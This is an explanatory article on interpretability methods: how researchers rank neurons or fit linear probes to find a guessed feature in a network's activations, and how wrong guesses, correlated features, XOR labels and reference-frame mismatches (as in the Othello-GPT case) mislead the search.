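# Searching neural networks for a guessed feature, and what goes wrong when the guess is wrong

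## How do researchers search a network for a feature they have guessed?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Developers choose the training procedure and the data, but they don't specify what the finished network computes between input and output. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. In one of its oldest and most common methods, a researcher guesses that the network represents some property of its input, such as whether a review is favourable or whether a line of code opens a loop. The researcher collects examples with and without the property, runs the network on them, and looks for differences between the two groups in the numbers it computes internally.

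### Activations, neurons, directions and features

A network processes an input $x$ in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation, which researchers treat as a vector $h(x)$ with $d$ coordinates, often several thousand. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives the individual coordinates in those layers a special status, and each one is called a neuron. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the neurons are in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, whose individual coordinates don't have this special status.

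A direction is a set of $d$ weights $w$. The value of an activation $h(x)$ along the direction is the weighted sum $w \cdot h(x) = w_1 h_1(x) + \dots + w_d h_d(x)$. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

The researcher hopes to find a feature, which is roughly a property of the input that the network represents internally. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had earlier objected to definitions based on human concepts because they exclude features people do not understand. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, he preferred to call features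 the independent units into which a representation decomposes. The loosest definition, any function of the input, also seemed unsatisfactory because it treats a "car and cat detector" as no different from a car detector. The dispute matters to anyone who starts from a guess, because the property a researcher writes labels for (the proposed feature) may not be the property the network represents (the model's feature).

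The search would be easy if every neuron stood for one feature. Some neurons roughly do, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that they seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with $d$ coordinates has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the directions of the features must overlap, and each neuron helps represent several features. Overlap does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together, and the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained on artificial data, did store extra features when those features were rare.

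Single neurons are still useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, matches verbs to their subjects. Neurons did about as well for this purpose as the units of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions.

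### The steps of the search

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) divides any reading of a concept from neurons into the inputs that the researcher shows the model and the arithmetic that turns the resulting activations into one statement per neuron. The study includes 188 programming constructs, such as Python's for loop.

The researcher has to state the proposed feature precisely enough to label examples by it. "For loop" could mean the word *for* or the grammatical role of opening a loop, and the word also appears in comments, text strings and other constructions. The negative examples determine which of these the search can tell apart. If the negatives were random snippets of code, a neuron that responds only to the word would look like a loop detector. Wilam's negatives contain the word where it does not open a loop, with a mix of nearby constructs that matches the positive examples.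 Variable names, nesting and length vary at the rates found in a reference collection of 253,398 Python files, so that the result does not depend on a single template.

Next, the researcher runs the network on every example and records the activations at a chosen layer and position. Wilam uses the loop's first token (a token is a word or word fragment), while other studies use the last token of the sentence. The researcher then scores either single neurons or a direction.

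A high score on the examples used to choose a neuron or direction is weak evidence that it represents the guessed feature. In $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to $d+1$ points however they are labelled, barring unlucky arrangements of the points. With sixty examples and four thousand coordinates, a linear classifier can therefore fit labels assigned by coin toss. Ranking single neurons carries a related risk, because among hundreds of thousands of candidates, a few will match a short list of labels by luck. Testing the chosen neuron or direction on held-out examples, which played no part in the choice, guards against both problems.

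Finally, the researcher names the result, almost always after the feature they proposed before the search, without measuring whether the name fits. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) shows how uncertain such a name can be. The study searched TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using records of emergency patients and a list of diagnostic codes as the concepts. When the network predicted hospital admission, the top-ranked neuron matched the code for transport accidents. Among patients with that code, the inputs most closely tied to the neuron were recent hospital stays, oxygen saturation and the triage severity score. Knauer and Rodner suggest that the neuron may encode signs of a chest injury from an accident. But those three inputs would fit a neuron for gravely ill patients in general at least as well, and no diagnostic code represents severe illness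 in general.

### Ranking neurons and fitting a direction

The simplest score for neuron $j$ is the difference between its average activation on the positive examples $P$ and on the negative examples $N$:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_j(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_j(x)$$

Some neurons' activations vary more than others, so a difference of 0.5 can be large for one neuron and negligible for another. Wilam divides each neuron's difference by the spread of its activations on ordinary code to make the scores comparable. Other researchers prefer the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random positive example activates the neuron more strongly than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

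Small choices in the scoring rule change which neurons a search finds. A neuron can signal a property with a fall in activation as well as a rise, so *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, reverses the AUROC for neurons whose activations on the concept are mostly negative. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), between 63% and 72% of the neurons specific to English had a negative average activation on English text, and a rule that counts how often a neuron is positive misses all of them.

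To fit a direction, the researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation. A linear probe for two classes has the form

$$\hat{p}(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The vector $w$ is the direction. A cheaper alternative needs no training at all. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples, $\mu_0$, from that of the positive examples, $\mu_1$:

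$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The $j$-th coordinate of $\Delta\mu$ is exactly the score $s_j$ above, so one subtraction yields both a ranking of neurons and a direction.

The difference of means and the direction found by a trained probe can differ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two classes, whereas a probe uses every training example and can find a better dividing line. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the exact relation for an idealised case in which both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The direction that separates them best is then $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which corrects the difference of means, $\Delta\mu$, for noise that neurons share.

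A small example shows what the correction does. Suppose that the classes' mean activations differ by 1 on neuron A and not at all on neuron B, that both neurons have a variance of 1, and that their noise has a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means puts all its weight on A and reaches an AUROC of about 0.76. The best direction subtracts 0.9 times B from A, which cancels most of the shared noise, and reaches about 0.95. Neuron B gets a large weight even though its average activation is the same with and without the proposed feature, so it is unsafe to infer a neuron's meaning from its weight in a probe.

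| | Ranking single neurons | Fitting a direction |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | each coordinate $h_j(x)$ separately | one weighted sum $w \cdot h(x)$ |
| Source of the weights | none needed | training a probe, or subtracting class means |
| Usual measure | mean difference, AUROC, average precision | accuracy or AUROC on held-out examples |
| Result | a list of neurons, best first | one vector with $d$ weights |
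| What it can miss | a feature spread over many neurons | a feature that no single weighted sum captures |

### Three early searches

Around 2015, researchers were still inspecting neurons by hand, and according to Barez and colleagues, they found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Over the same years, probes became more common in language research. Much of the current search method comes from three papers published in 2017.

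Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a linear classifier for sentiment on its activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. The weights showed that the classifier relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. They also held the unit at a fixed positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, and the reviews were mostly favourable or unfavourable accordingly. This remains the model of a successful search, supported by the unit's effect on the generated text as well as by the classifier's accuracy.

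Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested a long list of guessed concepts instead of one. They assembled images in which people had marked 1,197 visual concepts, from colours to objects, mostly pixel by pixel. For every unit of an image network, they found the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. They measured overlap as the area shared by both sets of regions divided by the total area they covered together. A unit counted as a detector if its overlap with a concept exceeded 0.04, and they labelled it with its best-scoring concept. To test whether concepts match individual units better than random mixtures of units, they randomly rotated the activation space of one layer, which mixes the units but preserves all the layer's information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

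Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, represented a concept as a direction in the network's activation space. The user collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. Kim and colleagues then measured the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along this vector raises the network's score for "zebra". Because even a random set of images yields a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and kept only concepts whose results were consistent.

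### The search in 2026

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used both forms of the search. The proposed features were the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and the examples were the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire, each labelled with its trait. They trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token, at every layer of Llama 3 8B and several similar models. Because they had so few examples, they trained on 59 statements, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for all 60. Accuracy rose steeply in the early layers and levelled off about a fifth of the way through the network. They also ranked the 60 statements by each neuron's activation and used average precision to score how near the top the statements for a given trait came. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each trait clustered in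 layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, and different traits shared few of them.

The probe result is solid evidence of what a classifier can read from the activations, but its implications for personality are less clear. Each prompt told the model to answer with one of the five trait names, so the activation at the last token may reflect the answer the model was about to give. The neuron lists call for more caution, because taking the top 1,000 of roughly 459,000 neurons always returns 1,000, however weak their scores. The ranking also favors neurons that distinguish one trait from the other four, which by itself keeps the lists from overlapping.

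Stricter criteria leave far fewer neurons. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) studied TabPFN again and tested whether each neuron was significantly associated with a diagnostic code and significantly selective for it. Selectivity is the share of the neuron's total association that belongs to that one code. Less than 1% of neurons passed both tests. The total covers only the codes on the list, so a shorter list gives higher selectivity, and a neuron can look specialised when it is also associated with concepts that aren't on the list. In the earlier study by Knauer and Rodner, the highest selectivity was 0.73, so even that neuron was not what neuroscientists call a "grandmother cell", which responds to only one concept.

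Researchers keep using the method despite these caveats, partly because it takes little computation. Ranking neurons requires no training beyond that of the network itself, and a probe reuses activations that the network computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports probes that detect misuse better than prompted language models do, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their accuracy is still disputed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes on their own as less accurate than classifiers built on language models, though they can score every token while the model is still writing. The search also produces a number, which makes it easy to compare layers, models and methods. Finally, it starts from a question somebody already has, such as a company wanting to know whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack,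 who would have little use for a catalogue of everything else the model represents.

### Searching without a guess

The alternative is open-ended search, in which the researcher looks at what activates each neuron most strongly, or decomposes the activations into recurring parts, and then tries to name what has turned up. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this approach, which starts with the network's components and looks for their roles, from one that starts with roles and looks for components that fill them. Open-ended search is slower, and the names it produces can be wrong too, but it can reveal features the researcher did not expect, whereas a researcher who begins with a list of predicted features stays focused on that list.

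Sharkey and colleagues make the same complaint about probing in particular. A probe needs labels, and researchers must define a concept before they can label it, so probing can find only concepts they were already looking for. Sharkey and colleagues add that a probe detects correlation, and the network may not use the information the probe detects. They would therefore treat a successful probe as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test. Barez and colleagues gave much the same advice almost two years later.

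How serious this is depends on how often networks solve problems in ways people would not predict, and Sharkey and colleagues list several cases where they did. Image classifiers have recognised elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, used Fourier transforms, a method researchers understood only after analysing the network's internals. Someone who guessed that the network carried digits would have searched for a step it did not use.

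A longer list of guesses reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit matching a concept absent from their list of 1,197 would score poorly, however clear its meaning to a person. In a milder case from the same paper, their procedure labelled a unit "crosswalk", while a person looking at the same unit had written "horizontal lines".

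## Why does a wrong guess give either nothing or a convincing wrong answer?

The result of a search depends on how the positive and negative examples differ in the features the network represents, regardless of what the researcher was looking for. A simple model of activations makes this precise and explains why the same wrong guess can yield nothing with one dataset and a high score with another.

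### What the difference of class means contains

Suppose that the network represents $m$ features. Feature $i$ has a value $f_i(x)$ on the input $x$ and a direction $d_i$ of its own, and the activation adds up the directions, each multiplied by its value:

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

The last term is noise that averages to zero in both classes. Real networks fit this picture only roughly, since it assumes that features add up and that each one needs a single direction. The picture still allows for superposition, because the directions may overlap.

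Averaging the activations over the positive examples $P$ and the negative examples $N$, then subtracting, gives

$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta_i\, d_i, \qquad \delta_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} f_i(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} f_i(x)$$

The gap $\delta_i$ is the average value of feature $i$ among the positives minus its average among the negatives. For a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0), the gap is the share of positives that have the feature minus the share of negatives that have it.

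The proposed feature affects this result only through the choice of examples. Each feature contributes its direction in proportion to the difference between its averages in the two sets, so a feature with equal averages contributes nothing. The same holds for ranking single neurons, because the score $s_j$ of neuron $j$ is the $j$-th coordinate of this sum.

If the guess is right and the examples differ in nothing else, only one term of the sum remains, and the search returns the direction the researcher wanted. If the network does not represent the guessed feature, the sum has no term for it, so the search returns a blend of whatever other features differ, or zero if none do.

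A right guess can also produce a blend. *ConceptBasis* (2026) points out that when two concepts tend to occur together, the directions estimated from class means lean toward each other, even if the true directions are perpendicular. Take two features, A and B, each present in half of the examples, with perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose B occurs in 80% of the examples with A and 20% of those without. By the formula, a search for A returns $d_A + 0.6\,d_B$, and a search for B returns $d_B + 0.6\,d_A$. The two results are 28 degrees apart instead of 90.

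*ICON decomposition* (2026) cites a case that Erogullari and colleagues found in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Beards and neckties both appear almost exclusively in pictures of men, and the concept activation vectors for the two pointed in nearly the same direction. Steering an image generator along the "necktie" vector also added facial hair, such as moustaches.

The unwanted terms may have nothing to do with the subject of the search. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) writes an estimated direction in much the same form, as the wanted direction plus background directions for things like prompt format or language. It subtracts the average activation of each background group, which removes the differences between groups. But someone has to identify the groups first, and the researchers did so by looking at plots of the activations.

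Cancellation can also remove the feature the researcher meant to find. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, studied 17 concepts in 29 language models, using about 250 pairs of sentences per concept. The negative sentence in each pair was supposed to be close in meaning to the positive one but lack the concept. When human raters checked a sample, only 45% of their ratings for "moral valence" were "valid", because the negatives were morally bad instead of morally neutral. Any feature for "this sentence is about morality" would then have a similar average in both sets and cancel, leaving a direction that runs from bad to good. The pairs for causation and deception had a milder version of this problem. Accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem, because a probe can separate opposites perfectly.

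### Why a trained probe's weights are different again

A trained probe can put a large weight on a neuron that carries no information about the label, as in the example with correlated noise. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why this is normal. They wrote for brain researchers, some of whom read a classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain a mental process takes place.

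Haufe and colleagues distinguish patterns from filters. A pattern describes how strongly a signal shows up in each measurement, while a filter is the set of weights that extracts the signal. In the model above, the directions $d_i$ are patterns and a probe's weights $w$ are a filter. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else that varies. Each weight depends on both requirements, so its size and sign don't show whether the signal is present in that measurement.

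In one of their examples, which works like the earlier one, two classes have means of $+1.5$ and $-1.5$ on one channel and identical means on another, and the noise on the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to turn a filter back into a pattern. For a single probe,

$$a \propto \Sigma_h\, w$$

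where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes pooled. In the example, the weights are $(1, 2)$, the variances are 3.27 and 0.15, and the covariance is $-0.30$. The pattern is therefore $(3.27 - 0.60,\; -0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67,\; 0)$, which correctly assigns nothing to the uninformative channel.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this idea to concept activation vectors. They planted artificial concepts in image datasets, such as timestamps printed on some photographs of skin lesions. They then found each concept's true direction by comparing the activations for the same image with and without the concept. In every convolutional layer of the network they tested, the trained classifier separated the examples better than the difference of means did, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction. A researcher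 who chooses a direction by accuracy alone can therefore pick the one that represents the concept less faithfully.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) argues that when the data contain a structured distraction, which can be noise or another feature, the distraction largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) shows that if a second feature's direction is not perpendicular to that of the feature of interest, the dividing boundary tilts, and the vector perpendicular to the boundary no longer points along the feature of interest.

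Converting the weights into a pattern does not fix a wrong guess. Pahde and colleagues show that with a two-class label, the pattern is the difference of class means. The conversion undoes the noise cancellation and gives back the blend $\sum_i \delta_i d_i$, which still includes every correlated feature.

Training a probe offers some protection against a correlated feature, but only when the guess is right and the probe can use the guessed feature instead. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction to the example with features A and B. In a search for A, feature A is constant within each class, so the activations hardly vary along $d_A$. Feature B varies within each class, which makes it a less reliable guide. The best linear probe therefore gives $d_A$ about 28 times the weight of $d_B$, whereas the difference of means gives it less than twice the weight. If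 the network does not represent A at all, the probe has only B to work with, so it puts all its weight on $d_B$ and still labels 80% of the examples correctly.

### A sports neuron that passes for an athlete neuron

Suppose a language model has a neuron for sport but nothing that represents athletes specifically. A researcher who guesses "athlete" collects texts about athletes as positives and random other texts as negatives. The neuron fires on 95% of the athlete texts and 10% of the others. As an athlete detector, it therefore classifies 95% of the positives and 90% of the negatives correctly, for an average of 92.5%. The sentiment unit found by Radford and colleagues, the classic example of a successful search, scored almost the same on film reviews.

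Now the researcher draws the negatives from sports coverage that is not about athletes, such as articles on stadium financing or ticket prices. The neuron still fires on 95% of the positives, but it also fires on 90% of these negatives, so its accuracy falls to 52.5%, barely better than chance. The network and the proposed feature are the same as before, but the gap has fallen from $\delta = 0.85$ to $\delta = 0.05$. For a neuron that is either on or off and a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the accuracy and the AUROC both equal $(1+\delta)/2$.

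A few difficult negatives are not enough to reveal the error. If one negative in ten came from such sports coverage, the score would still be 88.5%. Testing on held-out examples doesn't help either if they come from the same mixture, and a larger dataset only makes the estimate of the misleading 92.5% more precise.

Better negatives also have limits. If the negatives are sports coverage, a neuron for personal names might top the ranking, because articles about athletes probably name more people than articles about stadiums do. Each choice of negatives rules out the features it balances between the classes, and the researcher can only balance features they have thought of.

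Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can do without learning its concept. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, they trained an ordinary probe on the activations of an image classifier. They then ran it on images without horses and collected its false alarms. They trained a second probe to tell these false alarms from other horse-free images, so none of its training examples contained a horse. On a test with real horses and other objects, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for chance.

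Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. The result shows that accuracy is a poor guide to what a probe has learned, but it does not establish where the 74% comes from. The false alarms may include images, such as a picture of a cow, that mistakenly activate a genuine horse feature. A probe trained on them could then find the network's horse feature even though none of its training images contained a horse. The two probes' directions were similar, with an average cosine of 0.62, but some similarity was inevitable because the first probe had selected the second one's examples.

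### A label that leaves nothing to find

A wrong guess can also cancel every term in the sum. Suppose a network represents two features of a product review: $a$, whether the text is favourable, and $b$, whether the star rating is high. A researcher guesses that the network represents whether the text and rating disagree. The label is then the exclusive-or (XOR) of $a$ and $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

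| $a$: favourable text | $b$: high rating | Label: mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four combinations are equally common, half of the mismatched reviews and half of the matching ones have favourable texts. The same is true of high ratings. Both gaps are therefore zero, neither feature correlates with the label, and both class means are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. But the two features together determine the label.

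Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, does no better. If all the weights start at zero, the probe predicts a probability of one half for every review. The slope of its error with respect to each weight is then a sum of terms $(\tfrac12 - y)$ times the feature's value, where $y$ is the label, and these terms cancel over the four points. Because the error function is convex, a point with zero slope has the lowest possible error, so training leaves the probe at chance.

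Other straight lines can do better than logistic regression here, but none gets all four points right. If one did, $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ would be positive at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and adding those two values gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. It would also be zero or negative at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and adding those gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$, a contradiction. A line can get three of the four points right, for example by predicting a mismatch whenever either feature is present. So 75% accuracy on an exclusive-or label is not evidence that the network computes the combination.

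With real data, the search will not return exactly zero, because chance differences between the samples leave a vector of noise. This vector can be long in a layer with thousands of coordinates, but testing it on held-out examples reveals that it is noise.

### Decoding an exclusive-or does not show that the network uses it

The argument so far assumes that the network represents only $a$ and $b$. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that language models sometimes represent the combination too. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each of about 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half negated with "not". Linear probes on an intermediate layer of Llama 2 13B, an open language model, could almost perfectly separate the statements that either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not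 both, from the rest.

This is possible if the network has a third direction, $d_c$, whose value is the exclusive-or itself. The gaps for $a$ and $b$ remain zero, the gap for the third direction is 1, and the difference of means is $d_c$. Such a direction was surprising, since Marks had chosen the combination because it seemed useless. Training must have contributed to it, because when Marks shuffled the network's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but no longer scored above 75% on the combination.

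Readers of the post suggested several explanations. One was interference. A network may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, and a probe can pick up any consistent difference. Another was that some combinations, plausibly including those with "not", help to predict text, so a network might compute many combinations and use only a few. The evidence for the effect itself is mixed. One reader tried the experiment on another model, with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in place of "not". Probes scored over 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on the combination, though the reader had low confidence in this early result.

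On either explanation, a probe can read a property from the activations even if the rest of the network does not use it. The observation also implies a risk for ordinary searches. Suppose a researcher looks for $a$ in data where $b$ is always absent. The exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$ then equals $a$ on every example, so the difference of means is $d_a + d_c$. On new data where $b$ is always present, the exclusive-or is the opposite of $a$. If $d_a$ and $d_c$ are perpendicular and equally long, their contributions cancel and the classifier's accuracy drops to chance.

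Marks noted that probes usually transfer to new data much better than this. A likely reason is that combinations have shorter directions than basic features. If $d_c$ is a third as long as $d_a$, its contribution is only a ninth as large, and the classifier still works. In Marks's data, the combination accounted for much less of the variation in activations than "Alice" or "not". A probe for true statements transferred well from "Alice" to "Bob" but less well from plain statements to negated ones.

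### How the guess and the network can differ

A proposed feature can fail to match the model's feature in several ways, and the sports neuron and the exclusive-or are examples of two. The table gives an example of each way, and all but the neckties example are invented.

| Mismatch | Proposed feature | Model's feature | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different reference frame | the team on the left is winning | the home team is winning | anything from nothing to a high score |
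| Broader feature | athletes | sport | a high score with easy negatives |
| Narrower feature | sport | tennis | a low score with few false alarms |
| Correlated feature | necktie | man | a high score until the data break the link |
| Several features under one label | sport | tennis, football, rowing and so on, separately | weak neurons but an accurate direction |
| Several dimensions | day of the week | position on a circle | a direction that captures part of the feature |

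If the guess uses a different reference frame from the model's, the outcome depends on how often the two frames agree in the data. The team on the left is winning if the home team is on the left and winning, or on the right and losing. If the home team plays on the left in half of the examples, the label is uncorrelated with the model's feature, as in the exclusive-or case. If it plays there in 80% of them, the gap is 0.6 and the search returns a "left-hand team" neuron with 80% accuracy. Researchers encountered this kind of mismatch in a network trained on the board game Othello.

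A search can easily miss a feature narrower than the guess. If a tenth of the sports texts are about tennis, a perfect tennis neuron has a gap of 0.1 and scores only 55% as a sports neuron, even though every text that activates it is about sport. A vague neuron that fires on 70% of sports texts and 30% of other texts scores 70%, so it may rank higher.

The same arithmetic applies when one label covers several features. Suppose ten neurons each represent one sport and the sports are equally common. Each neuron scores 55%, but a probe that adds them up separates sports texts from the rest perfectly. Someone who ranks neurons could conclude that the network barely represents sport, while someone who fits a probe could claim to have found a general "sport" direction. Neither result shows whether the network represents sport as a general category.

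A feature with several dimensions breaks the assumption that each feature has a single direction. Some networks, for example, arrange the days of the week around a circle, and any one direction captures only a day's position along a single axis.

### Three reasons for finding nothing

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a failed probe the simpler problem, because low accuracy makes the failure obvious. The cause is harder to identify, because the network may not represent the feature, or may represent it in a form the search cannot detect, or the estimator (the procedure that turns activations into a direction) may be too weak.

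Henry's study directly tested weak estimators by comparing the difference of means with logistic regression in six language models and all 17 concepts, for 102 combinations. Both methods used the same layer, the same 400 training sentences and the same 100 held-out sentences. The two sentences in each pair are close variants, so Henry kept them on the same side of the split to avoid training a probe on a near-copy of a test sentence.

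Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.965 for the difference of means. Logistic regression added 0.119 in the 22 combinations where the difference of means scored below 0.95, but only 0.002 in the 54 where the difference of means was at least 0.99.

Those failures clustered on four concepts: threat severity, causation, authorization and deception. On all but deception, logistic regression matched or beat its own overall average, so the activations contained information that the class means missed. Haufe and colleagues' account of filters suggests how this can happen. The class means may differ, but the activations may also vary widely along the line between them for unrelated reasons, and a trained probe can cancel much of that variation. A researcher who had tried only class means might have concluded that these models represent causation poorly.

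But the probe recovered the labels, which may not match the concept. For some concepts, including causation, the negative examples were often opposites, so the causation probe may have recovered that contrast instead of whether causation was present. Deception was the only concept on which both methods did worse, at 0.976 and 0.880, and Henry suspects the labels. Logistic regression had far more weights than training examples, so it should have had little trouble with clean labels if the information was there.

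Wrong labels can weaken a direction predictably. If a share $r$ of the labels in each class is swapped at random, every gap is multiplied by $1 - 2r$, which is zero at $r = 0.5$. Henry found that about 72% of the pairs for another concept, data exfiltration, had been labelled the wrong way round. Under this formula, the factor is $-0.44$, so the direction is reversed and less than half its original length. Henry corrected the labels and repeated the extraction.

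An estimator may also need more data. Henry models the agreement between two directions, each estimated from its own set of $n$ pairs, as

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n}$$

where a larger $c$ means that a model needs more pairs for a stable estimate. The median value of $c$ was about 49 for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 3.3 for GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI. Solving for a cosine of 0.95 gives $n = 19c$, or about 930 pairs for Gemma and 63 for GPT-2. With 250 pairs per concept, the study had too few for Gemma. A trained probe could still read the concepts from Gemma's activations, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.999 on held-out pairs.

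Poor results can also come from the choice of text. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) used differences of means to test whether a language model represents which objects are instances of a mathematical structure. The average AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, no better than word statistics. The study traced the failure to decisions the researchers made before fitting anything, namely which texts to average, at which position to read the activations, and what to subtract.

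A more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, can detect features that a linear probe misses because they have the wrong form, but it can also succeed by computing a feature that the network doesn't represent. In the review example, it could solve the task by computing the exclusive-or itself from $a$ and $b$. Sharkey and colleagues note that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between the activations and the concept, which is how much information about the concept any computation could extract from the activations. The classifier's success would therefore show that the activations contain $a$ and $b$, but not that the network ever combines them.

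## What did the Othello-playing network show about a wrong guess?

In a well-documented case, researchers correctly guessed that a small transformer trained on the board game Othello kept track of the board, but they used the wrong reference frame, describing the board differently from the way the network represents it. They could check each description against the true board because the rules of the game determine the contents of every square after every move.

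### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, and a move can flip discs several squares away, so working out the state of the board from a list of moves takes some effort.

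Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It had eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. Each game was a sequence of tokens, one for each square played, and the network learned to predict the next token. It was not given the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

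The researchers then searched the network's activations for the state of the board, guessing that the network represented each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly. Their error rates never fell below 20%, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

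Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a form that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The comparison with the untrained network supported part of this conclusion, because if the nonlinear probe had been reconstructing the whole board from traces of the moves, it should have done well on the untrained network too. But the probe could still have been doing the last step itself, by combining simpler features that the network represents linearly.

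Interpretability researchers disagreed about which explanation was right. Chris Olah predicted that the probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was nonlinear.

### From colours to players

In March 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* how looking at a single neuron led to the answer, in an investigation that took about 20 hours. Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one so that a square called C0 was no longer a legal next move. Nanda then ran the network on the altered game, copying in one neuron's activation at a time from the original game. Copying a single neuron in layer 5 restored 75% of the lost score for C0.

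To find out what this neuron responded to, Nanda averaged the 30 boards, out of about 3,000, that activated it most strongly. Swapping the colours on every other move made the pattern clear. The neuron fired when C0 was empty, D1 held an opponent's disc, and E2 held a disc of the player about to move. These three squares are consecutive on a diagonal, so playing C0 traps the disc on D1.

The neuron therefore responds to a white disc on D1 when Black is about to move, and to a black disc there when White is about to move. A search that ranked neurons by how well they predict "D1 is black" would have scored this neuron poorly, even though its meaning is simple.

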